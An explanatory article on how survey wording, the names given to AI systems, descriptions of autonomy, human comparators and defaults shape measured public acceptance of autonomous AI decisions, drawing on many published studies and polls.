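# How question framing shapes measured public acceptance of autonomous AI decisions

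## What a survey question about AI decisions measures

Since the mid-2010s, pollsters, companies, governments and academics have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of their questions are about whether a computer system should make decisions such as how to steer a car, whom to pick out as a suspect or when to fire a weapon. An autonomous decision is one that a system makes and carries out without a human approving that particular case. The share of people who say they would accept such decisions can range from under a tenth to a majority, depending on the question. Answers vary widely even within a single survey, such as Round 9 of Global Dialogues, an international series of surveys on AI. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how the pollster asks the question.

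In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys of public opinion about AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They drew on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies, dating from 2014 to 2023. Over half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023, and about 75% of the questions went only to people in the Global North. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on wording. They note that an earlier question can influence answers to a later one, and that people who cite a result often leave out the arguments pollsters presented before the question. They also know of no study that systematically compares the many questions used to gauge general sentiment about AI. They see surveys as one way to give the public a voice, but note that surveys have distinct limits as a form of participation.

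### Five things "acceptance" can mean

Suppose a welfare office wants an AI system to decide benefit claims. A pollster could put at least five questions about it:

- Would the system decide claims better than the staff do?
- Would you feel comfortable with the system deciding claims?
- Would you let it decide your own claim?
- Should the law allow the office to use it?
- Would you rather have the system or an official decide?

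A person can say yes to some of these questions and no to others without contradicting themselves. Someone may think the system is more accurate than the staff and still feel uneasy about it, or may want an official to handle their own claim but see no reason to ban the system for everyone else. A newspaper could report a yes to any of the five as "acceptance", but two surveys that ask different questions from this list measure different things.

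Researchers do not use the word "acceptance" consistently. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reserve it for willingness to use AI and distinguish it from perception, attitude, opinion and trust, but they note that the literature often uses these terms interchangeably. According to Dreksler and colleagues, even the older research on attitudes to new technologies has no agreed distinction between acceptance, support and acceptability. In their database, 88% of questions are about what people know, believe or judge, 7% about behaviour and 4% about feelings. Little of the evidence therefore concerns what people would do if an AI system were deciding their own case.

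Surveys that put several versions of a question to the same people show how much the choice of version matters. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. The surveys asked about support for each technology, willingness to use it and worry about its safety. Among the 564 people in the 2020 sample who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, 32% would ride in one, and 15% were unconcerned about safety. Support was almost always higher than willingness to use. One exception was the group who hailed rides almost daily, of whom 62% supported autonomous vehicles and 85% would use them, but this group had only 13 people, too few to draw conclusions from.

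Questions about support and questions about trust also get different answers. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) asked 1,008 Americans whether they supported various uses of AI and whether they trusted them. Support was about 0.05 higher than trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Kreps and colleagues call this a paradox and try to explain it by people's beliefs about AI, such as the hope that later versions will be more trustworthy. But the gap was nearly the same for fully autonomous systems (0.049) as for systems under full human control (0.052). It may therefore have more to do with the two words, since "trust" seems to be a stricter standard than "support" whatever is being judged.

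### How people arrive at an answer

The discussion so far has assumed that respondents already hold a view and that the only difficulty is which view the pollster asks for. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubted that most people have views as detailed as surveys demand. They began with the finding that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions twice, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

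In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that people change their survey answers because many have no real opinion and pick an option almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. These responses came to be called non-attitudes. His critics held that people do have stable attitudes, which vague questions measure with error. Zaller and Feldman found both accounts inadequate, because Converse's treated every changed answer as a sign of having no opinion, while his critics' left half or more of the variation in answers largely unexplained by calling it error.

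Their own model rests on three axioms about "considerations", by which they mean reasons for favouring one side of an issue:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer a question by averaging across the considerations that happen to be salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, but those a person has thought about recently have a better chance.

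A person may have six reasons for letting an AI system decide benefit claims and four against, each equally likely to come to mind. If they answer a survey question based on the first reason they think of, they will say yes about six times in ten without ever changing their mind. A sentence about wrongful refusals just before the question would make one of the reasons against more likely to come to mind. Zaller and Feldman report that a teacher wanted more government spending in May 1987 because the schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher did not mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big.

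Zaller and Feldman tested the model with interviews of 457 people, 360 of whom were interviewed again a month later. Among respondents who described their thoughts just after answering, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those who had to stop and think aloud before answering, about 75% did. People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when the remarks came after the answer and about 0.4 when they came before. The difference could mean that some people found their reasons afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of it to coding errors, and they concede that the correlations alone do not prove that the thoughts produced the answers.

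Not every opinion changes with the framing of a question. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), Zaller found that new question frames changed the pattern of support in two of four issue areas. Zaller later acknowledged that the book that developed the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

Survey answers about autonomous AI decisions seem likely to shift easily with a question's framing. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many surveys ask about AI without saying where or how it would be used. Zhang adds that people often rely on existing rules of thumb even when they consider particular uses of AI in daily life. In a survey across eight countries, 24% of open-ended descriptions of AI called it futuristic, often with a reference to science fiction. In 2018, most Americans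 assumed that Google Search and Netflix recommendations did not use AI. Many more people knowingly use AI now, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day may have firm views about chatbots and none about AI decisions on benefit claims.

Questionnaires seldom let respondents say they don't know. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the survey questions in the database offer "don't know" as an answer. They also cite a 2022 Ipsos poll that asked about a politician who did not exist. In that poll, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person, and another 6% "a fair amount".

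### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, wording will affect their answers. Whether this reflects badly on them depends on what the wording changed. Druckman (2001) quotes definitions of "frame" that range from a decision-maker's picture of the options and outcomes to a story line that gives events their meaning. For surveys about AI, the useful distinction is between equivalence frames and emphasis frames.

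Equivalence frames are different wordings of the same facts. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) described one AI prediction to some participants as an "80% probability of success" and to others as a "20% probability of failure". A neutral version gave both figures in a table, in random column order. If more people follow the same forecast under one wording than under the other, some of them are responding to something other than the forecast. Anyone who would follow it under only one wording is inconsistent, unless they took the choice of words as a hint. They may, for example, hear a warning when a speaker mentions only the 20% chance of failure.

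*Equivalence and emphasis frames* defines emphasis frames as focusing on different aspects of an issue, without carrying logically equivalent information. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 30% of Americans supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Someone could oppose development in the first case and support it in the second without being confused. An arms race is a reason, good or bad, to support development, so a respondent who hears about one is judging a different proposal.

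Both problems, what "acceptance" means and what the wording adds, can occur in the same question. Horowitz and colleagues found that autonomous weapons were an exception to their pattern. On a four-point scale, general support in 2020 averaged 2.03, while support for using the weapons averaged 2.31. But the item on use specified a military mission of high importance to US national security. It changed the kind of acceptance being measured and also supplied a justification, so the averages cannot show how much each affected support.

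Clean tests of equivalence are rare outside the laboratory. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman write in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that almost none of the large political science literature on framing has examined equivalent descriptions of actual problems and their possible solutions. Most known framing effects on policy questions therefore come from differences in emphasis, and these effects don't prove that the public is irrational or has no opinion.

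### How researchers identify a framing effect

Comparing two polls cannot isolate the effect of wording if the polls also differ in other ways. In May 2023 the polling company YouGov found 19% of British adults optimistic about the impact of AI and 35% pessimistic. In the same month the Office for National Statistics, Britain's official statistics body, asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and found 41% on the positive side of the scale and 27% on the negative side. Wording may explain why pessimists outnumber optimists in only one of these polls, but the polls also differ in their answer scales and in how they found respondents. Other pairs of polls differ in date as well. Sampling methods vary widely in this field. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues report the sampling method, 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments, and 18% used probability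 samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

A split-ballot experiment removes these rival explanations. The researcher randomly assigns each person in one sample to one of two versions and changes nothing else, so any difference beyond chance must come from the version. Zaller and Feldman recount an example from the Cold War. Interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans outright whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% then agreed to admit communist reporters.

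A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the sample is split in half to compare two wordings, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is about 6 points, so an ordinary poll will miss small framing effects. Experiments are also scarce. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and 12.4% were survey experiments.

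Many experimenters report their results as odds ratios. If a share p of people say yes, the odds of a yes are p/(1 − p). In the reporters experiment, the odds were 0.73/0.27, or 2.70, in one half of the sample and 0.37/0.63, or 0.59, in the other. Dividing 2.70 by 0.59 gives an odds ratio of about 4.6; a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. About twice as many people said yes in the first half as in the second, though the ratio is easily misread as "4.6 times as many people". The same ratio can also correspond to very different changes in the share who say yes. Here the share rises 36 points, from 37% to 73%, but the same odds ratio would raise a share of 5% only to just under 20%.

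A split ballot usually tests one change at a time, while a conjoint experiment tests several at once by showing people profiles whose features vary at random. Kreps and colleagues combined five fields of use (cars, armed drones, surgery, content moderation and police surveillance), three degrees of autonomy, three levels of precision and three kinds of regulator into 135 possible profiles. Each respondent rated only a few. Because the features were combined at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of autonomy by subtracting the average rating of all profiles under human control from the average for all profiles with full autonomy. This difference is called the average marginal component effect.

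On a five-point scale of support, full autonomy lowered the rating by 0.13 compared with human control, while a mixed arrangement made no detectable difference. Raising precision from 85% to 99% added 0.39. All the features together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in support, and the rest came from differences between respondents and noise in individual answers. The effect of precision was three times that of autonomy, but this ratio depends on the levels the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that people care three times as much about precision. Raising precision from 85% to 90% added just 0.12, so the two effects would have been about the same size in an experiment that stopped at 90%.

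## The name and description given to the system

Kreps and colleagues varied how autonomous and how precise the systems in their profiles were, but survey writers also have to choose a name for the system. A program that sorts job applications could be "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm" or "a computer program", and opponents of autonomous weapons call them "killer robots". The name can be most of the information respondents have about the system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that many researchers have told participants little more than that "a computer" or "an algorithm" would make a decision, without explaining how or how well it worked.

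### What each name brings to mind

Langer and colleagues ran two experiments on names. In the first, 397 native English speakers, 78% of them from the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, with no information about what the system was for. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about six properties. "Tangible" here means that the term brings a clear picture or shape to mind, and "human-like" means that the thing has intentions, desires, emotions and so on. The average ratings were:

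| Term | Tangible | Complex | Controllable | Familiar | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.89 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.41 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer | 4.19 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 2.91 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
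| Decision support system | 2.05 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Machine learning | 2.15 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Robot | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.43 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Technical system | 2.50 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54 | 1.74 | 3.88 |

The term used for the system accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% of the variation in tangibility, but only 11% to 18% for the other four properties. Participants rated artificial intelligence about as competent as a computer program, but less familiar and harder to control. They also rated it the most human-like of the ten terms. Its score of 2.39 was below the midpoint of the scale, however, so on average they disagreed that AI has a mind of its own. Langer and colleagues published these results before the release of ChatGPT, and AI would probably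 score higher on familiarity today.

Different names also make people think of different machines. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and the political scientist Allan Dafoe showed everyone the same list of ten technologies and asked which of them used artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each person was asked about only one of these terms, chosen at random (the questions and answers are in *Appendix B* of their report). Among those asked about AI, 36% selected Google Search, compared with 52% of those asked about automation. For industrial robots, the figures were 40% for AI, 65% for automation and 68% for robotics. Statistical tests in *Appendix C* show that the term made a difference for nine of the ten technologies. The exception was social robots, which between 59% and 64% of people selected, whichever term they were asked about.

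These percentages are probably too low. Almost a third of the people asked about robotics failed to tick "industrial robots", and Zhang and Dafoe found that such omissions correlated with signs of inattention, such as finishing the survey unusually fast. But random assignment should have spread careless respondents about evenly over the four groups, so inattention can't explain the differences between the terms.

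A change of name is an equivalence frame only if respondents know that both names refer to the same system. Someone who supports limits on "AI" but not on "automation" may be thinking of a talking robot in the first case and a car factory in the second, in which case the two answers are consistent.

### Fairness and trust under different names

In their second experiment, Langer and colleagues described a particular decision, using two situations from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a factory system uses data on past breakdowns to assign an employee called Chris to check a machine component. In the other, a system evaluates Chris's performance at a call centre from the content and tone of recorded calls. Each of the 622 participants read one situation, in which the decision-maker was called either "a manager" or one of six terms for the system. All of them read that the decision-maker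 acted "autonomously without human intervention". They then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the task well.

| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluation | Fairness, assignment | Trust, evaluation | Trust, assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
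| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

When the system evaluated Chris, participants rated a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.05 points higher on fairness than "artificial intelligence" and 1.19 points higher on trust. When the system assigned work, they rated the statistical model lowest of all the terms on both measures. The task had a much larger effect than the name. Participants rated artificial intelligence 2.62 points fairer when it assigned work than when it evaluated work, and the average difference across the six terms was about 2.3 points. No name brought the evaluation system's score close to the manager's 5.80.

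Langer and colleagues write that "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" did better than "artificial intelligence" overall, but the regression coefficients they base this on apply only to work evaluation. For work assignment, "algorithm" scored 0.11 points higher than "artificial intelligence" on fairness and 0.21 points lower on trust. The groups were also small, with 40 to 48 people each, so a fairness gap of less than about 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. In the evaluation task, the fairness gaps between "artificial intelligence" and "robot", "automated system" or "computer program" were all below that level.

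The strong result for "statistical model" there is hard to explain, since the term had the lowest competence score of the ten in the first experiment. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who dislike the idea of a machine doing a task look harder at what they know about the machine, including its name. This could explain why names mattered more for evaluation than for assignment, but not why the same name came first in one task and last in the other.

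The experiment was also a partial replication of Lee's study, which had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, trust in the system was significantly lower than trust in the manager. They conclude that the choice of term can decide whether a replication succeeds. But Lee's result did not replicate even with Lee's own term, "algorithm", so something other than the name, possibly just chance, must also have contributed to the different results.

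### Definitions and examples

Pollsters can guide what respondents picture by defining the system before asking about it. Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and added that it can do so "without explicit human instructions". Each respondent then saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14. The list included translating languages, blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting which films someone will watch, but no weapons, driverless cars or decisions about bail or benefits. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

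Drawing the examples at random prevents any one of them from swaying the whole result, but it doesn't correct the slant of the list, since every respondent saw five items from it. Someone who has just read about spam filters and skin cancer has reasons to support AI fresh in mind, which are considerations in Zaller and Feldman's sense. The 41% is therefore best read as support for AI of roughly the kind on the list.

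What people picture when they hear "AI" may also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey in which the share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Some of this rise could be because the spread of chatbots changed what people picture, although the survey asked about specific uses, such as detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums.

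### Two pictures of American opinion in 2025

Two large polls show how much answers can depend on the exact question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025), an American research organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults. It first defined AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave recognising speech or pictures as the example. It then asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, 10% were more excited and 38% felt both equally.

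A few months earlier, the polling company Ipsos (2025) had asked people in 30 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the United States, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. A journalist could use the first poll to report that the country is worried, and the second to report that it is evenly divided.

The polls describe AI differently. People can often choose whether to use "products and services", while "increased use in daily life" affects everyone. But Pew also asked about feelings where Ipsos asked about benefits, and this probably matters more. When Ipsos asked Americans about their feelings, still using the phrase "products and services", 64% said AI made them nervous and 38% said it made them excited, which is much closer to Pew's result. The excited share is still far above Pew's 10%, partly because Ipsos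 let people agree with both statements, whereas Pew counted people with equally mixed feelings separately.

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post on the blog Second Raven, offers another explanation. In October 2025 the blog put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults and used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking of. Most had thought of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among those who considered only how AI affects individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

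Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviews cannot show this, because nobody randomly assigned people to think about society. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to mention job losses, and some people may have come up with their reasons only after answering. The repeat survey produced a rather different overall result, with 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing. About 30% of Second Raven's respondents did neither, compared with 17% of Ipsos's American respondents, so the two surveys may have offered different answer options or reached different groups of people.

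### Describing a system as autonomous or sentient

A description can also give the system abilities. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, Corion switches itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing maths. This goes well beyond making decisions without human approval, since Corion also chooses its own goals. In the sentient version, Corion has feelings and sensations, and the same breeze gives it intense pleasure. The contrasting versions state that Corion lacks these abilities.

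Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful they thought AI was in general and how far they supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | More perceived harm; no effect on bans | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | More perceived harm; more support for bans |
| 3 | 741 | More perceived harm; no effect on bans | No effect on harm; less support for bans |
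| 4 | 1,451 | More perceived harm; no effect on bans | No effect on either |

Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful in every experiment, but it never changed support for bans. The difference in perceived harm was about half a point in the first experiment, and in the fourth and largest, autonomy explained only about 0.3% of the variation.

The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by about half a point and support for bans by about 0.6 points. But people who read this description also rated Corion about 37 points more autonomous on a scale from 0 to 100, although the text did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that this is why a sentient Corion seemed threatening. In the last two experiments, they therefore told every participant whether Corion was sentient and whether it was autonomous,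 and the effect on perceived harm disappeared. The effect on support for bans reversed in the first of these experiments and disappeared in the second. They mention the arrival of ChatGPT between the experiments as another possible reason for the change.

The questions about bans concerned developments such as "AI-enhanced humans", which have little to do with an office assistant. A description of Corion might have had more influence on whether people would allow it.

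### Where the name makes no difference

In several comparisons, the name had no detectable effect. Langer and colleagues also asked participants in their first experiment to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the system would do 13 tasks worse or better than a human. Ratings for the other nine terms did not differ significantly from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points. Ratings varied more between tasks, by up to 1.8 points, with weather forecasting rated highest and diagnosing mental illness lowest. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a system directly with a human, they take every name to mean simply "not a human".

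The effect of a name may also depend on how researchers measure opinion. In the second experiment, names affected answers to the single questions on fairness and trust, but not scores on a seven-item scale of whether the procedure was just. If a name raises answers to one item and lowers answers to another, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

Zhang and Dafoe found that the name had no effect on answers to a question about policy. They randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, and between 82% and 84% agreed with each version. Few people would say that a powerful technology needs no careful management, so agreement was likely to be high whichever name was used. Respondents had also already read the definition of AI and the list of its uses.

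Pew's survey results point the same way, though less firmly because they do not come from an experiment. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in December 2022 it dropped "computer programs" from the question. The share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%, then rose to 52% by August 2023 with no change in the question. In the 2025 survey, Pew used "artificial intelligence" throughout and asked what role it should play in different areas. The share who wanted it to have no role was 12% for forecasting the weather, 22% for identifying suspects in a crime and 73% for advising people about their faith in God.

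Changing a system's name shifted ratings of fairness or trust by at most about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. This largest shift came when people were asked about a use they disliked and a system they knew almost nothing about. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when respondents also learn how a system was tested or that it is right in 95% of cases, but they did not test this.

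## The alternative the AI is compared with

A respondent may know what a system is and what it does, but not who would decide in its place. If a welfare office doesn't use AI for benefit claims, an experienced official might decide them, or an overworked one, or applicants might wait months for any decision at all. The comparator is the alternative, stated or imagined, against which respondents judge the AI system. Researchers handle it in four main ways:

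- They describe only the AI system and ask people to rate it, as Kreps and colleagues did with their profiles of cars, drones and police surveillance.
- They describe one decision, tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI system did, and compare the ratings. Langer and colleagues did this with Chris's manager.
- They ask people to choose between a human and an AI system.
- They ask people to choose between an AI system and a particular kind of human, such as an expert, another participant in the survey, a biased official or an elected representative.

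### Joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. A feature can decide the outcome in one and hardly matter in the other. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated an experiment by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee that compared the two. Participants imagined owning a consulting firm and offering a salary to a new graduate who could program in a language called KY. Candidate J had completed 70 projects in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. Candidate S had completed 10 projects and had an average of 4.9. Some participants saw both candidates and others saw only one. As in Hsee's experiment, participants who saw both gave more weight to experience than those who saw only one.

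The usual explanation is that few people know whether 10 projects is a lot for a new graduate, but a grade of 4.9 out of 5 is easy to recognise as excellent. When people see S alone, they therefore rely on the grade. Once they can compare S's 10 projects with J's 70, 10 looks low.

A comparison with human officials could change how people judge an AI system. If a survey says that a system decides benefit claims in nine days, most respondents won't know whether that is fast until they read that officials take forty. The comparison can also count against the system. Someone who reads about a single refused claim may think mainly about the claimant, whoever refused it. If the survey shows an official and an AI system side by side, the most obvious difference is that one is a machine, and respondents may give that more weight.

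### The same crash with a human or an AI driver

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, asked 529 people, mostly university students in Asia and South America, both to rate particular decisions and to give a general opinion. Each participant watched up to 15 animations in which a car cannot avoid hitting one of two groups of pedestrians. The driver swerves into one group, and participants rated this decision from one star (total disagreement) to five. Some read that the driver was an experienced human, others that it was an AI, and a third group rated a human first and then an AI.

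When separate groups rated the two drivers, the AI's decisions scored 0.10 stars higher than the human's. The margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.27, so the difference could be due to chance, but a large penalty for the AI is unlikely. Participants then rated their agreement with either the statement "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions" or a version about experienced drivers. Agreement was 0.66 stars lower for the autonomous cars. People rated the AI's decisions no worse than a human's but were less willing to say that it should be allowed to make them.

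Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suspected that people had answered the general statement on behalf of society. They therefore asked some participants for their own opinion "regardless of what society may think", and others for society's opinion. Average agreement for human drivers, across all versions of the statement, was 3.67. For autonomous cars it was 2.87 with the general statement, 3.29 when people gave their own opinion and 2.85 when they gave society's.

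If the general answer is a weighted average of the other two, the weight on society's opinion is (3.29 − 2.87) / (3.29 − 2.85), or about 0.96. On this reading, people who saw the general statement reported almost entirely what they thought others would accept. The estimate is rough. Other versions of the analysis put the weight as high as 1.20, but a weight in an average cannot exceed 1. The calculation also assumes that asking for a personal opinion would not change agreement about human drivers. If it raised that agreement too, the change would have little to do with AI.

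The AI was still rated 0.38 stars lower when people gave their own opinion, so beliefs about society explain only about half of the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from the difference between judging an act and granting a permission. In the animations, people could base their rating on who was hit and who was saved and pay little attention to the driver. The statement described no particular crash, so the kind of driver was the main thing left to judge.

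The participants who rated both drivers in turn gave the AI 0.10 stars less than the human. This difference, too, could be due to chance, but it is in the direction expected if seeing both drivers draws attention to which is the human and which is the AI.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), like Langer and colleagues when the system evaluated Chris, found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it was attributed to an AI rather than a human. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, they showed participants profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether the person would repay. They attributed the same assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst, and some versions were biased against women. Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst. The gap appeared after a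 single wrong assessment and widened when the errors were biased. Participants rated an unbiased model about the same as a biased human.

The loan assessments could turn out to be wrong, but nothing in the animations proved the driver wrong. This may be why only the loan experiment showed a penalty, though the two experiments also differed in their participants and subject. Whatever the explanation, people can object to an AI decision that they would accept from a human, and a survey that describes only the AI cannot distinguish this objection from dislike of the decision itself.

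### Choosing who decides

Survey designers who ask people to choose between a human and an algorithm must also decide which one is the default. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes an experiment by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch with about 4,000 people. Each participant read about a decision on a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a trial of a promising treatment or a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each participant a human or an algorithm as the default decision-maker. They then told participants each decision-maker's cost, speed, accuracy and use of private information, which also varied, and asked whether they wanted to switch.

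| Condition | Share who chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm was the default | 62% |
| Human was the default | 42% |
| Algorithm had the better price or benefit | 61% |
| Price or benefit was equal | 43% |
| Algorithm was faster | 57% |
| Speed was equal | 48% |
| Accuracy was equal | About 50% |
| No information about accuracy | 35% |

The default changed the share by 20 points, even though both decision-makers stayed the same. Some people may have taken the default as a recommendation, and others may not have cared enough to switch. But when the default was a human with a high error rate and the algorithm had a low one, 72% switched. A welfare office could see a similar default effect if it sent every claim to an AI system but let applicants ask for an official. More people would probably end up with the system than if they had to ask for it, and the office could mistake their inaction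 for approval.

Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that "moral panics over algorithms are overstated". But this figure is an average over the conditions they created, so it does not measure what share of people prefer algorithms in general. It would have been higher if they had offered a cheaper algorithm more often, and probably much lower if they had never mentioned accuracy.

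Bambauer and Risch also report that people were more likely to want a human when more was at stake. For the traffic fine, 56% chose the human, while 56.4% chose the algorithm for the coffee gift card. The bank loan does not fit this pattern, because 58.4% chose the algorithm even though a loan matters far more to most people than a gift card. The traffic fine was the only punishment among the four decisions, which may have affected people's choices more than the amount of money did.

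### When the human may be biased

The human in such a choice can be a fair official or one who dislikes people like the respondent. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, began by asking 118 people to imagine applying to two companies. At one, a "skilled and experienced" manager would decide whether to hire them, and at the other, a "highly sophisticated" AI program would. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI), and the average was 4.18. Yet 76.7% chose the manager. They also thought that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one participant explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

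In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 people that the human had a bias. Each person considered four decisions, on hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. The AI alternative in each case ignored characteristics such as race, gender and age. The results depended on whom the bias would help:

| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the respondent's favour | 63% | 37% |
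| Against the respondent | 19% | 81% |
| Unknown direction | 37% | 63% |

In the second experiment, a majority of participants preferred the AI to a biased human, even when the bias might have helped them. In the first, fewer than a quarter chose the AI, although participants already considered it more impartial. Mentioning the human's bias probably caused much of this difference, but the second experiment also covered other decisions, and its participants were told that the AI would ignore demographic characteristics.

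A third experiment used a less direct hint. In it, 318 people imagined being a retail manager who was either respected or looked down on in their profession, then chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. The AI was the choice of 19.3% of the respected managers and 41.4% of those looked down on. Most people in both groups still chose the human. The stories also made the less respected managers feel less qualified, so some may have chosen the AI for reasons other than concern about bias.

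Claudy and colleagues present these results as evidence that people value impartiality, but participants in the second experiment said which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan. A person who picks an official biased in their favour may still think that officials should not be biased. Their choice is weak evidence of whether they would want the law to let an AI decide for everyone.

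### Experts and fellow participants

In studies of algorithm aversion, people prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is as good or better. Studies of algorithm appreciation seem to contradict this, since people in them prefer the algorithm's judgment. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that studies that found aversion often compared the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation often compared it with other participants in an experiment.

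Hou and Jung tested whether they could produce both results by changing only the descriptions. Participants recruited online answered questions such as what percentage of a colour mixture was purple, saw a suggestion and could then revise their answer. Every suggestion was simply the participant's own answer plus or minus 6 to 9, whoever had supposedly made it. The measure of influence was:

(final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

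Someone who first answered 50, saw a suggestion of 58 and changed their answer to 54 would score 4/8, or 0.5.

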